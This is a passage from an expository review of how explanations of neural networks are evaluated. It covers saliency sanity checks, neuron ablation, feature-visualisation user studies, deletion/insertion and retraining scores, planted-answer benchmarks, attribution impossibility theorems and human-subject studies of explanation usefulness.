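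Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of pictures. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image, so maps from a trained network and a random one may both be right to highlight it. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two networks' maps should differ. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group, in this case the espresso. Guided Backpropagation's map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map for a random network highlighted both objects. Guided Backpropagation also passed on several tasks with altered digits.

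This refutes the broad claim that Guided Backpropagation's maps never depend on what a network has learned. But the maps did stay the same for ordinary photographs, where people would normally use the method. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on example maps, the kind of evidence Leavitt and Morcos warn about, rather than a similarity score. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a map that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it, but they object that the test is too weak. On their tasks, the plain derivative and Guided Backpropagation both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

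Hedström and colleagues have since revised the test in a way that answers some of these objections. Their version, which *REPEAT* (2024) adopts, no longer compares one map with another. It measures how complex each map is and calculates

(complexity for the random network − complexity for the trained network) / complexity for the trained network.

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25, and higher is better. A method that produced random noise would now score about zero, because its maps would be equally complex for the trained and randomised networks. The revision also randomises the whole network at once, so no trained layers remain. But it assumes that a map of an untrained network should be more complex, which may not be true of every method or image. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses the revision as one of several measures of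 heatmaps for remote-sensing images.

Other researchers still use the 2018 procedure, and some draw stronger conclusions from it than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heatmaps of a new image classifier changed a great deal when its weights were randomised. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, but the paper takes it as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

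### Whether selective neurons matter

Leavitt and Morcos's second case history is closer to their four-step example. Most of the experiments they cite concern class selectivity, which is how much a neuron's response varies across image classes. A neuron that responds to woodpeckers and little else is highly class-selective.

The ablation results they review are mixed. Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks with more selective neurons did no better on new images, and sometimes worse, and that selective neurons seemed no more important than unselective ones. Amjad and colleagues got the same result when they removed one neuron at a time, but when they removed many at once, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Redundancy would explain the difference, because removing one of ten neurons that do much the same thing would have little effect. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues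 found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

Ablation is also limited because the network learned its task with the neuron in place. A drop in accuracy shows only that this network had come to depend on the neuron, and another network might have learned the task equally well without one like it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity to the training loss, which forced networks to learn the task with less selective neurons. Reducing selectivity usually did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. In a follow-up study, it also made the networks better at handling naturally corrupted images.

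These results refute the claim that networks must develop class-selective neurons to perform well. They don't rule out that an ordinary network uses the ones it has, because a network can learn to do without neurons it would otherwise use. They also don't settle the hypothesis about curves, because a network could lose its woodpecker neurons and keep its curve detectors. Morcos took part in the first ablation study, and Leavitt and Morcos ran both training studies.

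### Synthetic images against photographs

Researchers often use feature visualisation to illustrate what a neuron does. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make the neuron respond more strongly. Supporters say the resulting image isolates what causes the response. For example, photographs that excite a neuron may all show dogs, with eyes, fur and snouts together, whereas a synthetic image might show only the eyes. If they are right, people who study synthetic images should predict the neuron's behaviour better than people who study photographs.

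In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with GoogLeNet, an older ImageNet classifier. They used whole feature maps rather than single cells. In each trial, the participant saw reference images that strongly activated one feature map and others that activated it least. The references were either synthetic images or real photographs. The participant then picked which of two new photographs would activate the feature map more.

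In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and they did little better than that without reference images. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. They did not do significantly better with feature maps chosen for their clear visualisations than with randomly chosen ones. The team had included photographs only as a baseline and had not expected them to be more helpful than the synthetic images.

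In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants. When participants saw only one reference image, they scored about 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. With the full set of references, they scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. The 72% is ten points lower than the score for synthetic images in the first experiment, so the size of the gap between synthetic images and photographs is less certain than its direction.

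The comparison may seem to favour photographs, since the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to natural images. But the task rewarded participants for matching similar pictures, and supporters of feature visualisation make the more specific claim that it reveals causes.

After comments from reviewers and audiences, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a feature map and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced the response most, and in the other, where it reduced the response least. Participants had to say which copy still excited the feature map more. Someone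 who knew that the feature map responded to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes were visible.

The experiment had five groups of 50 online participants. Those who saw synthetic images were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the key region scored 66% to 67%. The control group, which saw no references, scored 60%, so the visualisations added only about seven points. Compared only with the 50% expected from guessing, the benefit would have looked like 17 points. A simple rule that needs no references, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the online participants, so carelessness can't explain much of the result. However, the squares were all the same size and may not have covered the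 important features precisely.

Both studies used one old network, so they couldn't show whether newer ones would be easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task with nine networks and 767 units. More than 1,900 participants gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs were, if anything, harder. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network.

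With photographs, participants scored around 80%, but the two images they chose between were always the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the team also tried slightly less extreme images, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. Scores fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. Participants had learned to recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, but they understood little of what it does the rest of the time.

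Cost is a fair objection to requiring such experiments for every claim. Testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. But the data can also be used to build a cheaper measure. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an account of the same work, adds that the team checked the score's predictions in a new experiment with people.

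### Causal claims about a model's internals

The 2023 study was based on the assumption that each unit represents its own feature. If networks instead spread their features across many units, as in the rival hypothesis from the four-step example, participants may have done badly because single units are the wrong thing to explain. This problem has become more pressing as research has moved towards models' internal computations.

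In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply Leavitt and Morcos's standard to this newer work. They think it does better than heatmaps because researchers now often claim that changing a specific internal component will change a specific behaviour, which can turn out to be false. They still rate these hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A claim strong enough to guide repairs would need a stable causal unit, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Many current claims don't meet these requirements.

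Their main example is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers interpret each entry, or feature, as a concept and try to steer the model by turning it up or down. This sometimes works. In one case, promoting features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text) made a model better at coding problems that required regular expressions. But the same intervention can have different effects on similar inputs, or change behaviours it was not meant to affect. Features can also depend on the data researchers used to find them. A "refusal" feature that one team found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text.

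Sometimes the evidence fits two interpretations. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation program trained on texts in which every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. One of its neurons makes it choose the masculine form in Spanish. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the program is biased, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Ablating it would have the same effect on those texts either way. Telling the two apart would require sentences about female doctors or about men with other jobs.

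Without a stable unit, researchers can also easily escape refutation. If turning a feature down doesn't have the predicted effect, they can say that the autoencoder found slightly the wrong feature and look for a better one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes features that vary between training runs among the known failings of sparse autoencoders, and proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms. (Barez also co-wrote the paper by Lee and colleagues, so the two are not independent.) Leavitt and Morcos's strong hypothesis avoids this difficulty only because a single neuron is easy to identify, while testing their rival hypothesis requires first finding the right combination of neurons.

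### Exploration without a hypothesis

Some researchers would say all this comes too early. Biologists described cells before they had theories about them, and neural networks may be strange enough to need the same patient observation. Borowski and colleagues describe a "natural science" approach in which researchers study one network in great detail and make empirical claims that stand until someone refutes them.

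Leavitt and Morcos can accept nearly all of this. They don't require anyone to have a hypothesis before looking at a network, and they say an interpretability method can be useful just by suggesting one. Even researchers who take the natural-science approach expect their claims to face refutation eventually. The two sides differ mainly over when an observation may count as a finding. Leavitt and Morcos leave some room for pure discovery. They say that showing something exists is usually weak evidence, but can be strong if there was good reason to believe otherwise.

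The case for testing early is that experts' guesses about networks are often wrong. Borowski's team expected experts to outperform lay people, but the experts did no better. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested two plausible ideas about which units would be easiest to interpret and found support for neither. One idea was that they would be units that respond to one clearly defined spot in an image, and the other was that they would be units that respond rarely.

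Testing need not slow exploration down much, provided that the researcher tests on new data. ProtoTree's designers needed no hypothesis to notice a patch of sky on the path to the white-breasted nuthatch; they only had to read the tree. If they went on to claim that the tree would fail to recognise nuthatches photographed against leaves, they would need to test it on such photographs.

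## The view that explanations should be scored by their faithfulness to the model

The randomisation test requires no human participants, and some researchers think most evaluation should not involve them either. They argue that the truth of a claim about what a model computes does not depend on who reads it, so asking readers about it can only add error.

Readers often find explanations for wrong predictions convincing, as Kim and colleagues observed, and they may also reject correct explanations. In *RISE*, which introduced a heatmap method and two widely used scores, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) imagine a classifier that labels a photograph "car" partly because it shows a road. A heatmap that marks the road is correct, but anyone who expects it to mark the car will judge it wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues conclude that evaluating explanations without people is fairer to the classifier,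 as well as faster and cheaper.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) distinguishes explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. This distinction supports scoring explanations by their faithfulness to the model, because researchers who keep the heatmaps people find most intuitive may end up with justifications for decisions that the network made on other grounds.

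Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, go furthest. In their theory, researchers first decide what requirements a model must meet for a given audience to understand it. For people with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three: the model must use each concept as those people do, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them simply enough to follow. Whether a model meets these requirements is then a mathematical question that needs no user study.

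Barbiero and colleagues checked the second requirement on Steerling-8B, a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts. They scored how much of the model's sensitivity to small changes in its input passed through its most active concepts, from 0 (all of it) to 1 (none). The score fell below 0.1 with only about 500 concepts, which a survey of users could not have established. But 500 concepts are still hard for a person to inspect, as the researchers acknowledge, so the model could come close to meeting this requirement and remain difficult to understand.

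Barbiero and colleagues accept that researchers need to study users to choose the requirements. They cite Freiesleben and König for the claim that the rest can be done without studying users, but Freiesleben and König take a narrower position. They hold that conceptual analysis and mathematics can settle what counts as an explanation, but that only human studies can show which explanation is good for a particular person. They accept purely formal evaluation if earlier studies have covered that type of explanation, or if the purpose is only to estimate some quantity in the model. Automatic scores can therefore still be used in many cases, provided they measure faithfulness.

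### Deletion and insertion

To calculate Petsiuk and colleagues' deletion score, a program removes parts of a photograph, starting with those the heatmap marks as most important. After each step it records the probability that the network assigns to the class. If the heatmap is right, the probability should fall quickly. With n steps and a probability of pₖ after step k, the score is the area under the curve:

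D = (1/n) Σₖ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ)/2, for k from 1 to n.

Lower is better. Suppose the woodpecker photograph consists of four patches. One heatmap ranks them head, wing, branch, sky, and another ranks them in the reverse order. The network's probabilities for "woodpecker" might be:

| Patches removed | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sky first | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |

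The head-first map scores (0.65 + 0.25 + 0.075 + 0.025)/4 = 0.25. The sky-first map scores 0.65, which is much worse.

To compute the insertion score, the program starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the most important parts first, so a larger area is better. If the empty picture uses the same fill as the deletion test, the head-first map gets an insertion score of 0.65, because restoring the head first produces the same pictures as removing the sky first, in reverse order.

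Researchers still use these scores, with variations. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) introduces heatmaps for vision transformers, networks that cut a photograph into patches and calculate how much each should influence the others. It scores a map by removing patches in two separate runs, first from least to most important and then in the reverse order, and subtracting the second area from the first. The head-first map would get 0.65 − 0.25 = 0.40. The paper's own method averaged 0.38 on ImageNet. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) applies insertion and deletion to models that answer questions about images, and reports results separately for right and wrong answers, which makes sense because an explanation of a wrong answer can be perfectly faithful to the model.

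Both scores assume that a network's response to a damaged photograph reveals how it used the intact one. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion also rewards maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion rewards maps that spread importance more widely. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that blurring its heatmaps improved their insertion score and worsened their deletion score, so at least one score must have changed for a reason other than faithfulness.

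### Unfamiliar pictures and the choice of fill

Removing a pixel from a photograph means replacing it with something else, and the result is often unlike anything in the network's training data. Freiesleben and König object that networks are notoriously unreliable on such inputs, and that networks that perform equally well on ordinary data can give different outputs for them. They concede that these inputs are useful for debugging and checking robustness, but they think people mostly want to know how a model behaves on inputs it can handle reliably.

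The problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose the fill is black and the network misclassifies a black patch of sky as a crow. Removing the sky first might then cut the probability of "woodpecker" to 0.20, and the later steps might give 0.10, 0.05 and 0. The sky-first map would score 0.20 and beat the head-first map, although the sky was never evidence for a woodpecker.

Petsiuk and colleagues note that if a program restores an oval region to a plain canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred picture. For deletion they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can usually identify what is behind a small blur. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) blurs pixels for deletion too, while *What Helps—and What Hurts* sets them to zero.

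Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this choice matters, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches in four ways. Their "black" and "white" fills lay outside the range of values in the test scans, and a third fill was the darkest value in the scan itself. The fourth way, attention masking, drops the patch from the transformer's calculations instead of painting over it. These are some of the deletion scores:

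| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout follows how information passes between patches from layer to layer. With the black fill, no method did noticeably better than a random order. Poolpol and colleagues say this of fixed fills in general, but their figures for the other two fixed fills show a clear advantage for the best methods. They also stress that rankings depend on the fill, but the top two methods change places by less than the margin of error. The fill mainly changed how well the score separated a good map from a random one. Attention masking separated them best, but it works only for transformers.

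HiResCAM was meant to correct a flaw in Grad-CAM's faithfulness, yet its deletion scores were worse than Grad-CAM's in every column. Either the correction doesn't help with this network, or the deletion score doesn't measure the flaw it corrects.

A different bias arises when a heatmap method and a score remove pixels in the same way. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, RISE, makes its heatmaps by dimming random parts of the photograph to zero, many times over. The importance of a pixel λ is the average class probability over the pictures in which that pixel stayed visible:

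S(λ) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1],

where I is the photograph, M the random mask and f the network's probability for the class. RISE therefore samples the network's reactions to much the same damage that the deletion score inflicts, an advantage that gradient-based methods lack. Petsiuk and colleagues treated every method alike in their comparison, but this doesn't remove the advantage. Scoring with several different fills would at least expose it.

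*Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a method that learns to rank parts of an image by importance. The method faced a similar suspicion. To show that its good results were not artefacts of its training objective, the paper reports several further scores, including ROAD, a test variant that tries to avoid unfamiliar pictures altogether.

### Retraining the network

That test is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced. They made the damaged pictures familiar by training on them:

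1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the t% of pixels that the heatmap marks as most important with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

The score is the probability that the new network classifies a damaged test image correctly, R(t) = P(fₜ(xₜ) = y), where fₜ is the new network, xₜ the damaged image and y its true label. Lower is better, since damage guided by a good heatmap should remove the information a network needs.

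Hooker and colleagues showed why retraining matters by removing 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images at random. The original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on the damaged images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy was therefore due to the images being unlike those it was trained on, since much of the information needed to classify them remained.

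After retraining, the plain derivative, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad all did no better than a random choice of pixels. By this measure, SmoothGrad's cleaner maps were not more accurate. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues admit that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap was meant to explain, but they argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also admit that accuracy may not fall until every copy of some redundant information is gone, so they tested several values of t.

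*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that the reply is unreliable. In a simplified version of its counterexample, each picture has two pixels, randomly black or white, and its label is the colour of the first. A good network relies on the first pixel and a bad one on the second, so faithful heatmaps for the two networks differ. If both heatmaps are replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, the ROAR score improves, because removing the top-ranked pixel now always makes the label unrecoverable. But the heatmap no longer carries information about which network it came from. A heatmap can therefore score well on ROAR by locating information in the data, whether or not the network uses it.

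They then tested whether this happens with real images. They smoothed heatmaps with two simple filters that had no access to the network and so couldn't add information about it. One filter improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the other in 74. The filters also improved the score from ROAD, which removes pixels differently, in 78 and 76 comparisons.

The shape of the removed area seems to be the cause. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph in CUB, a retrained network was still 71% accurate if the missing half was scattered random pixels, but only 28% accurate if it was a single random rectangle. This may explain part of Hooker and colleagues' result, since they noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. A random rectangle would have been a much harder control to beat.

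### Pointing at the object

Localisation scores leave the picture intact and compare the heatmap with outlines or boxes that people have drawn around objects. The simplest is the pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). If the brightest point of the heatmap for "bird" falls on the bird, it is a hit; otherwise, it is a miss. The score for each kind of object is the proportion of hits.

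The paper introduced the game to compare how well different maps locate an object in a crowded scene, and the game suits that purpose. Using it to measure faithfulness assumes that the network relies on the same parts of an image as people do. When BagNet recognises a tench by the angler's fingers, a heatmap that correctly marks the fingers counts as a miss, while one that wrongly marks the fish counts as a hit. Localisation scores are therefore worst at catching unfaithful maps when the network relies on the wrong features, which is when explanations matter most.

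Localisation scores are still used. Both *Learn to Rank* and *Disentangling Hallucinations* report them on a set of ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, alongside deletion and insertion scores. A localisation score is easier to defend if the researcher knows from other evidence that the network relies on the object.

### Benchmarks with a planted answer

One way to know which features a model relies on is to construct its training data. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100,000 pictures in their BAM dataset had both an object label and a scene label. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the first network's accuracy fell from 91.1%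 to 9.7%, about chance level, while the second network's rose slightly. This establishes the relative importance of the objects, which matter much more to the object network's predictions than to the scene network's.

Yang and Kim defined success by three scores. The model contrast score is G(object network) − G(scene network), where G is the heatmap's average brightness over the object, and it should be large. The input dependence rate is the share of pictures in which the scene network's heatmap gives the pasted object less importance than the scenery it covers. For the input independence rate, they added a dog-like patch and adjusted it until the network's output hardly changed. The rate is the share of pictures in which the heatmap's brightness over the patch changes by less than 10%, a threshold they chose by eye.

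Grad-CAM did well on all three measures. The plain derivative did well on the second and third but had a low contrast score. Guided Backpropagation's maps barely differed between networks. Most of the other heatmap methods gave much more importance to the spot with the useless dog in over 80% of pictures. Methods that multiply by pixel values are especially prone to this.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, used a computer to draw entire birds from 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program can leave out the beak and draw a complete picture of a beakless bird, leaving no gap in the image to fill. Because the training images also include birds with missing parts, such a picture resembles images the network was trained on, and the network doesn't have to be retrained for each heatmap.

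The planted answer is how far the species' score falls when each part is missing. Hesse and colleagues' measure of correctness is

SD = 1/2 + (1/2N) Σₙ ρₙ,

where N is the number of pictures and ρₙ is the rank correlation, for picture n, between the importance the explanation gives each part and the actual fall. A perfect ordering scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.5. They also measured completeness, for example whether the parts marked as important are enough to preserve the prediction, and contrastivity, which is whether explanations for two species highlight the parts belonging to each.

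Across 24 combinations of networks and methods, BagNet had the best overall score, and correctness was a weakness of every method. Explanations often identified the important parts but ranked them badly. ProtoPNet did poorly. Of 1,000 patches that it matched to prototypes, only 510 shared a body part with the prototype, and 263 contained no part of a bird.

Flawed explanations may not be the only cause of the low correctness scores. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the planted answer treats each part as if it acted alone. But the network had to distinguish only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so it may not need all five parts. If the beak and tail together identify a species, and so do the wings and feet, removing the beak may change little even though the network uses it.

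Critics can also doubt whether results from pasted dogs and cartoon birds hold for real photographs. Yang and Kim accept that this isn't guaranteed, but reply that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Hesse and colleagues compare their work to laboratory research, and recommend using it alongside tests on natural images. They report that more realistic backgrounds and textures made little difference to the results, and that their findings about ProtoPNet agree with Kim and colleagues' study of people looking at real birds. These replies justify using planted benchmarks to reject methods, but are much weaker grounds for trusting a method that passes.

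### What some attributions cannot reveal

Mathematics can sometimes rule out a use of heatmaps before anyone runs a test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties. A method is complete if the importance values of all the features add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline, such as a black image:

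Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)].

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's importance depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features by comparing outputs with different features present.

An explanation can have these properties and still mislead about the effect of small changes, even when the model has only one feature. Suppose a bank's model f scores applicants by income, the baseline is an income of 0, and the applicant's income is 50. Completeness requires the importance of income to equal f(50) − f(0). If the score is 2 at both points but rises steeply around 50, income gets an importance of 0, although a small raise would help the applicant. If the score is 0 at the baseline and 2 at 50, but flat around 50, income gets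 an importance of 2, although a small raise would not change the score.

The theorem extends this to many features. For any two ways the model might respond to a feature near x, such as rising and falling, no rule for deciding between them from the importance values alone is guaranteed to beat guessing. Formally, specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity, where specificity is the rule's worst-case rate of correctly accepting the first possibility and sensitivity is its worst-case rate of correctly detecting the second.

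The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of x that the user cares about, and a class of possible models rich enough to vary freely outside that neighbourhood. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition. Most methods give the right answer for linear models, which don't meet it. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain derivative, which lacks completeness and is provably reliable for small enough changes. It concerns the worst case for a user who knows nothing else about the model, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads on every network.

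Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments with networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three of images. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods such as the plain derivative sometimes did much better on tables, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. (The team treated each pixel as a feature, which is a much finer question than whether the network used the bird's head.)

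*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Equally good models may rely on different features, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change from one to the next.

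These theorems support evaluating explanations without participants, because they hold for any reader, however expert. But they also show that satisfying a formal property is not enough. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. One of them checks whether the importance values add up to the change in output, so any complete method passes, including those that Bilodeau and colleagues found close to guessing.

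Their alternative is to state the question precisely and then query the model directly. For example, one can test whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects the output by changing those pixels at random many times and checking whether the output changes. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries will detect a 1% effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical for a watermark but not for a whole photograph.

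## The view that explanations should be judged by their usefulness to people

Some researchers think that because people ask for explanations in order to do something, an evaluation should measure whether the explanations help them do it better. The answer can depend on the task. If 20,000 queries show that a watermark affects a network's output, an engineer looking for flaws in the network can act on this, but a doctor deciding whether to believe one diagnosis probably can't.

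Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that many systems need no explanation. Hardly anyone asks why a machine sorted a letter by its postal code, because mistakes matter little or the problem is well understood. People want explanations when they can't fully specify what a system should do. Engineers can't list every situation in which a complex system might be unsafe, and a bank may want fair loan decisions without being able to define every kind of unfairness. An explanation lets someone check what accuracy figures don't measure. If that is its purpose, researchers should measure whether explanations help people find more errors, learn new facts or discriminate less.

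Kim and colleagues applied this argument to image classifiers. They objected that automatic scores don't measure how much a heatmap helps a person make a decision, so they designed a study in which participants had to pick out the correct prediction.

Moshkovitz and colleagues are stricter, and want experiments to establish whether explanations improve performance on a task, not whether users find them plausible, satisfying or even faithful. In one of their examples, a heatmap correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram, but the radiologist has already seen the lesion and gets no help with the diagnosis or the next step. They would keep automatic scores but treat each one as a hypothesis. For instance, a researcher who rewards stable explanations should first show that stability helps people with the task. They mainly criticize methods presented as helping people, and largely exempt research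 that studies a model's internals for scientific understanding.

### The purpose decides what to measure

If the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, researchers have to score people separately on the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Otherwise, when a classifier is right 90% of the time, someone who always agrees with it scores 90% without catching any errors. If the purpose is to predict the classifier's output, the right measure is forward prediction.

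Finding a bias requires cases in which the biased answer differs from the correct one. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. They chose photographs so that the classifier got half of them wrong. Participants who relied on their own knowledge of dogs would therefore predict its answers badly, while those who had noticed that it used the background would do well.

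The same team also tested whether people could learn from a classifier that had learned to separate similarly shaped leaves from two plant families. Lay participants had to work out which features it used, such as the veins or the leaf edge. The team again measured how well participants predicted the classifier's answers. A more direct test of learning would have asked them to identify new leaves themselves.

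Which method helped depended on the purpose, so it makes little sense to ask which is most useful without saying what for. Grad-CAM was the most useful for the husky classifier but gave no significant benefit with the leaves, and the reverse was true of the plain derivative. None of the six methods helped participants understand why a third classifier confused two species of fox.

A single explanation can help with one purpose and hurt with another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. The formula used either two features or eight, and some participants saw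 it while others saw only its predictions. For each of the ten ordinary apartments in the test, every participant saw the same predicted price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the display.

The researchers measured three things:

- **Forward prediction.** People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what it would predict.
- **Following good advice.** They followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature formula. They would have gained by doing so, because the model was more accurate than they were.
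- **Catching a mistake.** The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and priced it much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

A researcher who had measured only forward prediction would have recommended showing the formula. Participants saw the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation can't have been the problem. The likely cause was too much information. In a later experiment, the team added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when they had estimated the prices themselves beforehand. So showing the formula didn't have to do harm, but the team could learn this only by observing what people did.

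### Preference, trust and performance

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than measuring what they do with it, and the answers tend to be encouraging. Rong and colleagues' survey of user studies found that explanations made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on how well they actually understood it.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, tested whether preference and trust are a good guide to performance. They showed 102 online participants photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. Eighteen people had no help, 19 saw an AI's recommendation, and 65 saw a recommendation with an explanation. For half the plates, the explanation was four similar plates that the AI had put in the same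 category. For the other half, it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong a quarter of the time.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of participants who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

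Participants liked and trusted the ingredient lists more, but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes when using them. On the plates the AI got wrong, their accuracy was about the same as chance. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, because the AI was usually right. A team that reported only overall accuracy and satisfaction would have chosen the ingredient lists.

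Explanations of either kind raised overall accuracy from 68% with the recommendation alone to 74%. But a participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, so this gain doesn't show that people were thinking harder about the AI's advice.

In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same plates and predicted what the AI would decide. They scored 64% with both kinds of explanation, and this time most preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer, but can skip it and accept the recommendation when making their own decision. This is a reason not to use forward prediction as a stand-in for every other task. The researchers made up the explanations, so the experiment compares two formats rather than two real methods. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

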